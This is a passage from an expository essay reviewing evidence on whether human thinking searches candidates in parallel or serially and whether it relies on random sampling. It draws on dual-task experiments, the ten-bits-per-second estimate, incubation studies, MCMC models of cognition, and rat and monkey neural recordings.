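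### Shared capacity and practice

The main rival explanation is that people can divide a limited capacity for central processing between two tasks, so that both decisions go on at once, each more slowly than it would alone. Most of the classic experiments could not have detected this, because they told participants to respond to the first signal as fast as possible, and a person who can share capacity might sensibly give all of it to the first task. Pashler therefore asked participants to treat the tasks equally, and sometimes presented both signals at once. Most participants still finished one task well before the other, and the rest held back one response and gave both together. He conceded that a single study could not rule out sharing.

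Later evidence is more mixed. If people share capacity between two tasks, a harder second task should slow the first response too. Den Otter, Dame and colleagues note in *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* (2026) that some experiments fit this prediction. Bottleneck theorists can explain those results by splitting the choice of a response into two stages, only one of which has to queue. In *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997), Meyer and Kieras argued instead that people can apply two separate sets of rules at once, but queue as a strategy to keep the tasks from getting mixed up.

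Den Otter and colleagues looked for the stages in electrical recordings from the scalps of 24 people. Each person judged a colour and then, 300 or 1,200 milliseconds later, the pitch of a tone. The researchers trained a computer model to recognise three operations in each task, which they labelled encoding, central and response. They trained it on trials where the tasks did not overlap, then applied it to trials where they did. The order of the six operations varied between trials and between people, and it predicted how fast and accurately people responded. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed queue. But the method identifies when each operation starts, so a varying order doesn't prove that two central operations ran at the same time.

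This dispute matters less than it may seem to the question of parallel search. Suppose the two 200-millisecond choices share a fixed capacity equally. Each runs at half speed, so both finish after 400 milliseconds, which is when the second would have finished in a queue. Parallel search is attractive because extra candidates add little time, and people who divide a fixed capacity don't get that advantage.

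Practice shortens the delay but, according to den Otter and colleagues, does not remove it. People may learn to run the two tasks in parallel, or they may just get faster at each one. In the invented example, practice that cut each choice from 200 milliseconds to 50 would also cut the longest delay from 200 to 50, even if people still made only one choice at a time. Pashler suggests that practice may also let people select a whole sequence of actions as a unit. An experienced driver would then go through the bottleneck once where a beginner goes through it several times, much as a chess master sees a group of pieces as one chunk.

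These experiments all require two separate decisions, but a parallel search compares many candidates for one decision. There is good evidence that at least two candidates can be active at once. In a task devised by Barbara and Charles Eriksen, people press a key according to the middle letter in a row and try to ignore the letters on either side. They respond more slowly if the outer letters are assigned to a different key. The usual explanation is that the outer letters partly activate their own response, which competes with the correct one.

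If two responses can be partly active at once, it is odd that people can't choose two at once. In what he calls an after-the-fact conjecture, Pashler suggests that the brain may represent different responses as different patterns of activity in the same neurons. Several inputs can act on those neurons at once, but the neurons can't settle into two patterns at once. If he is right, each decision is a broad process of parallel settling, and separate decisions have to happen one at a time. That would still be far from a search through thousands of candidates, since the experimenter supplies only two or three competing responses in these experiments.

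### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put a number on how slow people are. They measured behaviour in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, or about ten keystrokes. With 30 equally likely keys, each keystroke would carry log₂ 30, or nearly five bits, and the typist would produce almost 50 bits per second. But English is highly predictable. Anyone who has read "the next let" can guess the following three letters, so those letters carry hardly any information. On average a character of English carries about one bit, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951, so the typist's rate is

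2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply if they have to copy random letters.

Finger speed does not limit the rate. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected his cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second, before making a turn. The record holders for memorising a shuffled pack of cards and a string of ones and zeros managed about 18 and 5 bits per second respectively. Some of Zheng and Meister's other figures are higher, such as 39 for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, though they point out that the speech figure counts much of the redundancy in language as information.

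A difference of four or five times hardly matters next to the rate at which information arrives. Each of the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. The ratio of input to behaviour is about 100 million to one. (The brain itself never receives the full billion. The retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before it enters the optic nerve, which carries at most about 100 million bits per second.)

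Zheng and Meister divide the brain in two. The "outer" brain deals with the senses and muscles, and it is massively parallel. The primary visual cortex, for example, has about 10,000 modules of some 100,000 neurons each, and every module analyses its own small patch of the scene. The "inner" brain combines a few selected bits with memories and goals to decide what to do, and it seems to do one thing at a time. A guest at a party can follow only one conversation, though the ears pick up a dozen others.

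Zheng and Meister don't think a shortage of neurons can explain this. The prefrontal cortex, which is central to planning and decisions, has about a billion neurons, roughly as many as the primary visual cortex, and they are wired in much the same way. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce the simple visual decisions that monkeys make in experiments, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Zheng and Meister therefore conclude that the mind is serial, though they start from the same uniform architecture that one of the LessWrong commenters mentioned in defence of parallel thinking.

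They offer two tentative explanations. The first nervous systems steered small animals towards food, and an animal that can only be in one place has no use for following several paths at once. Human thought may have inherited that design. Alternatively, the inner brain may need its billion neurons to switch rapidly among small tasks, each of which requires a different selection from the senses. By one count, making a cup of tea involves 45 such tasks.

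### Whether a slow output rules out a wide search

The figure of 10 bits per second measures the information in a person's behaviour, and an enormous search can produce very little of it. Choosing one of 35 legal moves in a chess position produces log₂ 35, or about 5 bits. A computer that examines a billion positions in ten seconds and then plays one of those moves outputs about half a bit per second. A beginner who moves a pawn at random after the same ten seconds outputs at most the same amount.

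Zheng and Meister's opening example doesn't show whether the brain searches in parallel. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can single out one thing among 2²⁰, or about a million, so someone who thinks of a thing in a few seconds has produced at most 20 bits. The count would be the same whether her brain had compared all million possibilities side by side or taken the first thing that came to mind. Zheng and Meister therefore need other evidence that the inner brain is serial. They draw on the refractory period, everyday examples such as the party, and chess players' accounts of considering one move at a time. Those accounts would miss any search that the players are unaware of.

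Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would raise the rate enormously. He found the argument nearly airtight for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that every measurement so far comes from people acting through ordinary bodies on fixed tasks. There could be a faster internal stream of plans or meanings behind that output, and its size remains an empirical question. Jiang nevertheless doubts that such a stream is many times faster than behaviour, because the brain's rhythms evolved to fit the speed of the body.

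Meister accepts that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle but says he has seen no evidence of it. Neith reports in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that Meister would like to find a case in which someone unconsciously learned something, or produced responses, much faster than expected. Looking for such cases would be a good test for a fast unconscious channel from the senses to behaviour, but it would miss a hidden search, which would improve the answers without producing them any faster.

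The estimate limits how fast people can search when they have to act on each candidate. Naming one candidate out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, so a person could report, write down or physically try out roughly one such candidate per second. A wide search in the brain would therefore have to generate and judge nearly all its candidates internally.

### Searching without being aware of it

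The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known description of such a hidden search in a 1908 lecture. He recalled working for two weeks on a class of functions without success. One night, after drinking black coffee, he lay awake and felt ideas colliding until pairs locked together, and by morning he had shown that some of these functions existed. Later he went on a geological excursion and stopped thinking about mathematics. As he stepped onto a bus in Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once and checked the result when he got home.

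Poincaré thought that his unconscious mind had been forming great numbers of combinations of ideas. Earlier conscious work had set the relevant ideas in motion, like atoms unhooked from a wall, and they then collided at random. He became aware of only the combinations that appealed to his sense of mathematical beauty. In this account, chance supplies the candidates and a learned heuristic filters them, which is very close to the LessWrong commenter's guess. Poincaré also noticed that unconscious work never gave him the result of a long calculation, only a starting point for one, as one would expect from a process that explores many combinations at once but carries out few steps in sequence. However, the evidence is one man's memory of events more than 25 years earlier. Poincaré himself considered that the break might merely have refreshed him, and he had no way to test this.

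Psychologists have tested many times whether taking a break helps people solve a problem. They interrupt people who are stuck, let them rest or do something else, and compare them with people who work without a break. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 such studies in a 2009 meta-analysis and found that a break, or "incubation" period, does help. The average benefit was about 0.29 of a standard deviation, so a typical person who took a break did better than about 61% of those who didn't. The benefit was larger when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand.

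The benefit of a break doesn't show that the unconscious mind searches during it, because a break could also help people recover from tiredness, forget a misleading first approach, or return to the problem in idle moments. Sio and Ormerod found that the benefit was smaller when people spent the break on a demanding task. This counts against an unconscious search with its own neurons, which an unrelated task shouldn't disturb, and fits the idea that people work on the problem consciously when they can. But for word puzzles that require a sudden insight, an easy task during the break helped more than rest. Conscious work and recovery can't easily explain that result, because rest gives the most opportunity for both. Forgetting a bad approach can explain it, because an easy task takes the mind off the problem. Unconscious work can also explain it, if that work needs some of the same resources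 as a demanding task.

In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the bolder claim that unconscious thought is better than conscious thought for complicated choices, partly because it can weigh many considerations together. In one experiment, people read twelve facts about each of four imaginary cars. Some then thought about the choice for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. More than half of the distracted people chose the best car, compared with about a quarter of those who had deliberated. If this result were reliable, it would be the most direct behavioural evidence for powerful unconscious parallel processing.

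The effect seems unreliable. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people, under the conditions that earlier work had suggested were most favourable, and found no advantage from distraction. They also combined the earlier studies and found that the positive results came only from small samples, which often produce large effects by chance.

In the Remote Associates Test, people see three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and look for a fourth that goes with all of them, here "cheese". In a 2013 study, Kevin Smith, David Huber and Edward Vul asked people to report every guess that came to mind. They measured how similar the guesses were in meaning using statistics on which words occur in the same contexts. Most guesses were related mainly to one of the three words. Successive guesses were also more alike than they would be if people came up with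 each one independently, which suggests that people partly base each guess on the one before.

A search that tested much of the vocabulary against all three cues at once should instead produce guesses that fit all the cues fairly well and have little to do with the guess before. So these results favour a serial search in which people move through memory from one word to its neighbours. However, typing out a wrong guess may keep related words in mind, and guesses that people never became aware of could follow another pattern. Each guess also comes from a memory of tens of thousands of words within a second or so, which is too fast for the brain to be going through the words one at a time.

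### Chater's argument against background thinking

The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argued in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) that unconscious background thinking does not happen. Like the hundred-step argument, his reasoning starts from the slowness of neurons, so the brain can solve a problem quickly only if a large network of them cooperates. If the same network worked on two problems at once, their signals would get mixed up. Most problems that people think about could draw on almost anything they know, so the networks for any two are likely to overlap. Chater concludes that the brain has to work on one problem at a time, and cannot work on mathematics while someone is consciously thinking about dinner. He allows exceptions for activities that use largely separate networks, such as walking and talking.

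He explains sudden insights without assuming that the mind works on problems unconsciously. A viewer can suddenly see a Dalmatian in a picture that looked like random black blotches, and nobody supposes that the viewer had been unconsciously solving it for days. On this account, Poincaré had spent two weeks learning his problem thoroughly but approaching it in the wrong way. When he next thought about it, he saw it afresh and solved it.

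Chater also had experimental support from a 2001 study with Elizabeth Maylor and Gregory Jones, which tested whether people can search their memories for two kinds of thing at once. If someone listing countries could also search for foods in the background, having both categories to draw on should speed her up. The researchers found no sign of this speedup. Their result agrees with the refractory-period experiments in which memory retrieval had to wait for other processing.

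The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the networks for different problems overlap so much that they would interfere. Interference is a matter of degree, and the letter experiments show that some competing activity can coexist. The argument also concerns only separate problems, so it doesn't rule out a network that compares several candidates for a single problem. The cooperation Chater describes is itself a kind of parallel settling. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about dinner and mathematics and still believe in parallel search within each problem.

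The best evidence against the stronger claim, that no progress occurs outside conscious thought, comes from a sleep experiment reported in 2019. Kristin Sanders and colleagues gave 57 people puzzles in the evening, each paired with its own sound. During the night, they quietly played the sounds for half of the puzzles each person had failed to solve. In the morning, people solved 31.7% of the puzzles whose sounds had been played and 20.5% of the others. Rest can't explain the difference, because everyone had slept on both sets. Deliberate effort during the night can't explain it either.

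So something useful probably does happen in the brain while a person isn't consciously thinking about a problem, but it may not be search. People who remembered the cued puzzles better also tended to solve more of them, so the sounds may have strengthened their memory of the puzzles and given them a better start in the morning. Chater could also answer that a sleeping brain has no conscious task competing with the puzzles. And if the brain does search overnight, eight hours is plenty of time to try candidates one by one.

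## Whether human guesses behave like random samples

Whether thought is partly random is a separate question from whether it is parallel. Most of the evidence on randomness comes from how people's answers vary.

### Judging from a few draws

In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the best possible predictions from real baking times, as if people knew the whole distribution and calculated from it. But individual answers varied, and their spread had about the same shape as the real distribution. If everyone had worked out the best answer with only small errors, the answers would have clustered around it. People seem instead to have thought of one or a few plausible baking times and answered from those.

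According to the sampling hypothesis, much of human judgement relies on considering only a few hypotheses, drawn at random so that the more probable ones come up more often. The ideal method, Bayesian inference, considers every hypothesis and weighs it by its probability given the evidence. That soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that just six variables have more than 3 million possible patterns of cause and effect.

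An experiment on categories suggests how few hypotheses each person considers. More than 100 people learned from examples to sort objects into two groups, and then classified seven new ones. On average, they agreed almost perfectly with a model that considers every possible sorting rule and weighs each by its probability. Individuals did not behave like the model, though. Each person's seven answers looked like the work of one or a few rules, and different people used different rules. This counts against a massive parallel search in this task, since someone who tested all the rules at once and combined the results would have answered like the average. (She could have tested them all and then picked one at random, but that would waste most of the work.)

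Vul and colleagues calculated how much people lose by using so few samples. Imagine a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport, when the bridge is faster on 70% of such days. A driver who knew this would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. Another driver imagines a single day and takes whichever route is faster on it, so she chooses the bridge with probability 0.7 and the tunnel with probability 0.3. She is right with probability

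0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If she imagines three days, the majority favours the bridge with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and she is right 61% of the time. The table also gives her average accuracy if the better route's chance of being faster is equally likely to be any value from 50% to 100%. The winnings are for 100 seconds of such choices, if each correct choice earns a dollar, acting on a choice takes one second and each sample takes a tenth of a second.

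| Samples per choice | Accuracy when the bridge is faster on 70% of days | Average accuracy | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50% | $50 |
| 1 | 58% | 67% | $61 |
| 3 | 61% | 70% | $54 |
| 5 | 63% | 71% | $48 |
| Unlimited | 70% | 75% | – |

The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing, and here further samples aren't worth the time they take. Vul and colleagues found that one sample was also best when each wrong answer costs a dollar, provided that acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

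Some decisions need more than a few samples. If a danger has a probability of 1%, five samples will miss it about 95% of the time, which is too often for a driver deciding whether to overtake on a bend. Michael Mozer and colleagues objected in 2008 that a model in which each person uses only two samples differs in kind from the Bayesian account, though they would have accepted a model that needed about 20. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians often use hundreds or thousands of samples, but reply that people need much less precision to choose well than to estimate a probability well.

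The argument for stopping early also assumes that each sample takes time. If the brain could draw a thousand samples at once, they would take no longer than one, and there would be little reason to stop at one. So if people judge from one or two samples, they probably can't draw many in parallel. People also seem to imagine only a handful of games when they judge a new board game, which suggests the same limit.

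### Markov chain Monte Carlo

A person would seem to need to know how probable each hypothesis is before they could draw hypotheses with the right frequencies, and those probabilities are hard to calculate. Statisticians avoid this problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which only needs to compare two hypotheses at a time.

Suppose someone wonders how long an unfamiliar cake takes to bake, and the possible answers are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 minutes. Given what she knows about cakes, the relative plausibilities of these answers are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. She doesn't have this list in her head, but she can compare any two answers once she thinks of them. A friend has just asked her whether the cake takes more or less than 70 minutes, so she starts at 70.

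1. Propose a nearby hypothesis. She goes ten minutes up or down at random. This time it is down, to 60.
2. Compare it with the current one. An answer of 60 is four times as plausible as 70.
3. Accept or stay. If the proposal is at least as plausible as the current hypothesis, she always accepts it. If it is less plausible, she accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two plausibilities, and otherwise stays where she is. Here she moves to 60.

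She then repeats the three steps from 60. A proposal of 50 would always succeed, and a proposal of 70 would succeed one time in four. Whenever she stays, the current hypothesis counts again as the next sample, so a run might go 70, 60, 50, 50, 60, 50, 40. In the long run, she spends 6/16 of the steps at 50, 4/16 each at 40 and 60, and 1/16 at each end, in proportion to the plausibilities. She never needs to add up the plausibilities to get 16. This saves little work with five answers but a lot with millions of hypotheses, because she would have to visit every one to compute the total.

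The drawback of this convenience is that the samples depend on one another and on the starting point, as Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) explain in *The samplr package*. Successive samples are alike because each is at most one small step from the last. In the example, runs that start at 70 minutes average 60.6 after two steps and 53.6 after five, while runs that start at 30 average 39.4 and 46.4. The effect of the starting point takes nine steps to fall below a minute.

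People show a similar bias, called anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls their estimates towards it. This would happen if they started sampling at that number and stopped before its influence had worn off. Stopping early may be sensible, because each later step in the example takes as long as the one before but removes less bias, about 30% of what remains.

*Where do hypotheses come from?*, by Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, uses MCMC to explain this and several other biases. It starts from the observation that people reason almost ideally when they are given the possible hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to think of hypotheses themselves. For example, suppose people are told that a photograph shows a table and asked how likely it is to also show something beginning with C. If the question gives a chair and a computer as examples, the chain starts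 among probable objects, and the estimate rises. If it gives a cow and a canoe, the chain starts among improbable objects and may stay there too long, so the estimate falls, even though the question covers the same objects. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects in one experiment, as their model predicted, but only partly confirmed its predictions about time pressure and distraction.

Bruckner and colleagues used the idea to explain differences between age groups, in a study that Castillo, Li and Sanborn describe. People move a bucket to catch bags that a hidden helicopter drops. Children and older adults are more likely to leave the bucket where it was, or to let irrelevant cues influence them. In the model, this happens because they draw fewer samples at a time before deciding whether to change their estimate.

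Anchoring is weak evidence for MCMC in particular, because any method that starts at the anchor and adjusts too little will produce it. Long series of answers from the same person are a stricter test.

### One chain or several

A single chain has trouble when the good hypotheses lie in separate clusters. People who list animals tend to name several pets in a row, then several sea creatures, then several African animals. A chain that moves by small steps can stay among the pets for a long time, because it has to pass through improbable hypotheses to reach the sea creatures.

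An algorithm called Metropolis-coupled MCMC deals with this by running several chains at once. One samples in the ordinary way and supplies the answers. The others are "heated", meaning they treat differences in plausibility as smaller than they are. At temperature *T*, a plausibility ratio *r* becomes *r*^(1/*T*), so a chain at a temperature of 4 accepts a step to a hypothesis 100 times less plausible about once in three tries, while the ordinary chain accepts it once in 100. The heated chains can therefore cross the gaps easily. When one of them finds a good cluster, it is likely to swap places with the ordinary chain, whose answers then jump to that cluster.

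*Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2018) looked for such jumps in people. Ten volunteers typed animal names as they came to mind, for up to an hour, and could repeat names. Most pauses between names were short, but a few were very long. The probability of a pause of length *l* fell roughly as *l*^(−*μ*), with *μ* ranging from 0.77 to 2.39 across volunteers. If *μ* is 2, a pause ten times as long is 100 times less likely, but very long pauses are still far more common than under a bell curve. The researchers treated a long pause as a rough sign of a long mental jump, and compared the volunteers' values of *μ* with those for the jumps that three algorithms made on an artificial landscape with 15 clusters. Independent draws gave a *μ* of −0.26, a single chain gave 0.04, and eight coupled chains gave 1.14, the only value in the human range.

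The coupled chains also reproduced a pattern in human errors called 1/*f* noise. When people try to tap out the same interval a thousand times, each error is related to the last one and, more weakly, to errors from long before, with the relation fading slowly. Independent draws have no such relation, and a single chain drifts in a different way. But only three of the 16 combinations of temperatures and numbers of chains that Zhu and colleagues tried reproduced both the long jumps and the 1/*f* noise.

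The results were less tidy in *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise* (Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2022), which fitted the algorithms to individual people and added Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the landscape to propose longer moves. Thirty people tapped out intervals of a third of a second, one second or three seconds, and coupled chains fitted 28 of them best. In animal naming, a single ordinary chain fitted seven of ten people best and had a slight advantage overall. One would expect the opposite, because statisticians invented coupled chains to deal with clusters, and animal names come in clusters, whereas guesses about one interval form a single hump. Zhu and colleagues suggest, reasonably but after the fact, that people use the same method everywhere because they can never be sure they have found every cluster.

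The animal results also depend on the assumed relationship between samples and typing times. A different assumption reduced Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's disadvantage from a factor of more than 300,000 to about 25. *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval* (2025) raises a related doubt about earlier models of memory search. A map of meanings built from people's own responses may already contain the clusters, in which case even a very simple algorithm can produce humanlike responses.

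### Asking people to be random

Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, compared more algorithms by asking people to produce random sequences. Twenty people called out the heights of British men or women as though drawing slips of paper from a bag, about one every two seconds for five minutes. In one round, they were asked to treat all heights as equally likely, and in the other to call out each height as often as it occurs in the population. Another 40 people learned seven syllables, such as "ca" and "ma", arranged in a row or a grid, then called them out at random.

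People depart from randomness in consistent ways. They repeated the previous height 1.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% in shuffled versions of their own sequences, and moved to a neighbouring height 22% of the time instead of 7%. They also tended to keep going up or keep going down. In the middle of the range, they reversed direction 41% of the time, while a random sequence does so about half the time. An ordinary chain takes small steps, but the direction of each step doesn't depend on the direction of the last. The researchers therefore included chains with "momentum", which tend to continue in the same direction.

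They compared eight models. One drew heights or syllables independently. Another, the schema model, applied learned routines such as counting upwards and switched between them to avoid becoming too regular. The other six were forms of MCMC that differed in whether they had several chains, proposals guided by the slope of the landscape, and momentum. Across the heights and the row of syllables, the model with all three features did best. It was about 7 × 10²⁶ times more probable than the second-best model, which was the same but without momentum.

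A factor that large shows only that one of eight models fitted much less badly than the others, and that model still repeated itself more often than people did in most conditions. In the row of syllables, the schema model fitted best for 19 of 20 people, and the evidence was about 25,000 to one against several chains, though the method was poor at telling the sampling algorithms apart there. The schema model was almost bound to lose on realistic heights because it can't produce a bell-shaped distribution. None of this affects the comparison of several chains with one in the two rounds of heights, which several chains won by a wide margin. That result and the tapping experiment are the best behavioural evidence for several chains.

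### What several chains would mean for parallel search

Several chains running together would be a parallel search, since each chain has its own candidate and tests it against alternatives. People might not notice, because only one chain supplies the answers. Chater co-wrote these studies and has also argued that the brain can work on only one problem at a time. The two views are compatible if all the chains work on the same problem.

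But this would be parallel search on a small scale. The 2018 simulations used between two and ten chains, and each chain is serial because every step starts from the result of the one before. Adding chains would help to find distant clusters sooner but wouldn't make any single chain run faster.

The same answers could come from a brain that advanced one chain at a time, as a computer with one processor does. That would be inefficient, since eight chains do eight times as much work for each sample they deliver. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater acknowledge that a single chain whose temperature rises and falls might also match the data. They know of a proposal for how a network of neurons could run several chains, but none that includes the different temperatures and the swaps. As a test, they suggest giving people a demanding second task, which should make them explore less if it reduces the number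 of chains available.

### From samples to confidence and response times

The sampling hypothesis would be more convincing if one process explained many kinds of behaviour. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) built a model in which a single stream of MCMC samples produces six measures that psychologists usually explain separately.

Suppose 24 dots flash on a screen, and a viewer has to say whether there were more than 25. Her samples of the number are 26, 24, 23, 22 and 24. If she stops when one answer leads by three, she stops after the fifth sample and says no. Her response time depends on the number of samples, so close questions take longer. If she has to estimate the number, she can give the latest sample, 24. For a range that she is 60% sure of, she puts the samples in order and takes the second and fourth, which gives 23 to 24. For the probability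 that there were more than 25 dots, she could simply count one sample in five, or 20%. The model instead adds one imaginary sample for each answer, to avoid extreme conclusions from so little evidence:

(1 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 29%.

Her confidence in her answer is the remaining 71%.

People do give ranges that are too narrow, which a few samples lying close together would produce. The imaginary samples can also explain why people sometimes judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, which it cannot be. Suppose A has a probability of 10%, and A and B together 5%. With 20 samples for A, the average judgement is (2 + 1)/22, or about 14%. If people take only five samples for the more complicated event, the average is (0.25 + 1)/7, or about 18%. The explanation works only if people take fewer samples for complicated events.

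The model's main attraction is its breadth, but Zhu and colleagues set out to reproduce the general pattern of many known effects, not to predict any one precisely. A rival model by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, "probability theory plus noise", explains the same probability judgements without imaginary samples. In it, people draw events from memory and sometimes miscount them. The two models predict identical averages, as Castillo, Li and Sanborn note, and differ only in how much a person's repeated judgements should vary. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that this variation disappears before judgements reach 0% or 100%, which the model with imaginary samples can explain.

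### Other sources of noise

Human answers would vary even without sampling, because people sometimes misperceive things or press the wrong button. Sanborn and colleagues argue that these errors are often minor sources of variation. When people choose twice between gambles of similar value, they change their minds about a quarter of the time. When one gamble is plainly better, they are inconsistent only about 2% to 5% of the time, although slips of the finger should be equally likely in both cases. In a 2016 study by Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues, people made decisions by combining several visual clues, and saw identical trials more than once. About two thirds of the noise in their choices came from randomness in how they combined the clues.

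But a calculation can be random without being a search, because each step might be imprecise, like adding up a bill while misremembering the subtotals. Sanborn and colleagues cite a comparison of models of perceptual noise in which simple sampling came only third, and nobody had yet applied the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler to the perceptual tasks that best demonstrate noise in the calculation.

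Work from 2026 supports the idea that noise arises inside the mind but doesn't identify sampling as its cause. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, people's estimates of numbers varied more when the numbers came from a wider range, and errors in making the response could not explain the pattern. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* found that part of the variation in people's choices between a familiar option and a less familiar one is deterministic, meaning it would recur if they faced exactly the same situation again.

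The 1/*f* noise has other explanations. Adding together as few as three fluctuating processes, some fast and some slow, approximates it well, and attention and tiredness could easily supply those processes. Zhu and colleagues reply that such explanations don't also account for the long jumps or for how people tap at roughly the right speed. They add that 1/*f* noise disappears when people only have to press a button as soon as a signal appears, so it seems to depend on active thought. This is a fair argument that the noise comes from doing the task, but doing a task could involve many processes besides coupled chains.

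Sampling does not have to take the form of MCMC either. In Bonawitz and colleagues' *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (2014), a learner keeps one hypothesis while new evidence fits it, and is more likely to draw another when the evidence fits badly. Bonawitz and colleagues propose this method, which also approximates Bayesian inference, as an account of human judgements. It needs only one hypothesis at a time, so it is about as far from massively parallel search as a sampling method can be.

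Learned shortcuts are harder to rule out. A person who has answered many similar questions may go straight from the question to a range of likely answers and pick one at random. Her answers would vary just as the sampling hypothesis predicts, but producing them would be closer to recognition than to search. Sanborn and colleagues give language models as an example of this kind of randomness, since these models usually draw each word at random from the probabilities they compute. There is also evidence that people reuse earlier work. In experiments Dasgupta and other colleagues published in 2018, the examples in one question biased people's answers to a related second question.

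A defender of sampling can answer that people need a way to handle new questions, and that a shortcut can supply the starting point for a chain of samples. Chess players do much the same when they use recognition to suggest moves and search to check them. On this view, people would sample less as they gain experience, so tasks as familiar as naming animals may be a poor place to look for sampling.

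## What brain recordings show during planning

Researchers can't determine from behaviour alone whether people run several chains of samples in parallel or advance them in turn. To find out, they need neural recordings fast enough to catch a switch from one candidate to the next. Most of the useful recordings come from rats and monkeys, because researchers rarely have a reason to put electrodes into a human brain.

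### One path per cycle in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, contains "place cells", each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Once researchers have mapped where each cell fires, they can infer a location from the cells' activity. This is usually where the animal is, but *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (Comrie, Frank and Kay, 2022) describes how place cells also fire in orderly sequences for places where the animal is not.

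While a rat is moving, electrical activity in its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Within each cycle of about 125 milliseconds, the location the cells represent typically starts just behind the rat and sweeps ahead of it. Kenneth Kay and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a maze offered two upcoming paths, the sweeps could alternate between them from one cycle to the next. This happened even while the rats were running, so it was not just a sign of hesitation.

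In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021) tested whether such sweeps predict where a rat will go. Nine rats learned to alternate between the side arms of a W-shaped maze, returning to the middle arm between visits. The researchers recorded about 44 place cells and 30 prefrontal cells at once. Before the fork, the hippocampal sweeps covered both side arms about equally and did not predict the choice. Similar sweeps in the prefrontal cortex favoured the arm the rat then chose and predicted it well above chance.

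Slower patterns of hippocampal activity already predicted the choice while the rat was still in the middle arm, so we can't conclude that the hippocampus just supplies the options and the prefrontal cortex picks one. On trials when the rats went the wrong way, the sweeps in both areas looked the same as on correct trials, but the activity the two areas had produced together before the rat set off was different. Tang and colleagues therefore think it plausible that the rats had chosen the wrong arm before they started running. If so, the hippocampus was still representing both options after the decision, and the rats may not have used the sweeps to make it.

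Strict alternation could be peculiar to forks, which have only two branches. Ujfalussy, Orbán and Peyrache (2022), in *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, analysed recordings from four rats searching for food in an open arena two metres square, where a rat can head in any direction. In each cycle, the cells might represent the whole range of likely paths, only the most likely path, or one path drawn at random. The researchers simulated 200 place cells working in each of these ways. The recordings matched the simulation of random draws and showed no sign that the cells represented a whole range of paths at one moment.

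Successive sweeps also differed more than independent samples would. If one sweep veered left of the rat's actual course, the next tended to veer right. In a Markov chain, by contrast, each sample stays close to the last. Contrasting sweeps cover the possibilities in fewer tries, which matters because a rat gets only eight sweeps a second, or about 16 if it takes two seconds to reach a fork.

The result depends on averages over thousands of cycles. Readings of location from a single moment were off by 16 to 30 centimetres, and a typical sweep was only about 20 centimetres long. The recordings also covered at most 242 of these cells in a session, so they can't rule out that other parts of the brain held other candidates at the same time.

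### Switching between values in monkeys

A similar alternation appears in monkeys choosing between rewards, with no path to plan. In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, Rich and Wallis (2016) recorded from an area just above the eyes that helps animals judge what things are worth. The monkeys had learned that different pictures stood for different rewards. The researchers identified the activity pattern for each value, then tracked these patterns moment by moment while a monkey chose between two pictures.

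Within a single choice, the activity alternated rapidly between representing the value of one option and representing the value of the other. The pattern of switching predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or waver. The alternation is therefore more closely tied to the decision than the rats' sweeps are, although the link is still a correlation.

These experiments offered the animals only two options. If a brain area could evaluate thousands of candidates at once, it would be odd for it to alternate between two. So the recordings are evidence against massively parallel search in the hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex, at least during simple choices.

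### Replay as a series of rollouts

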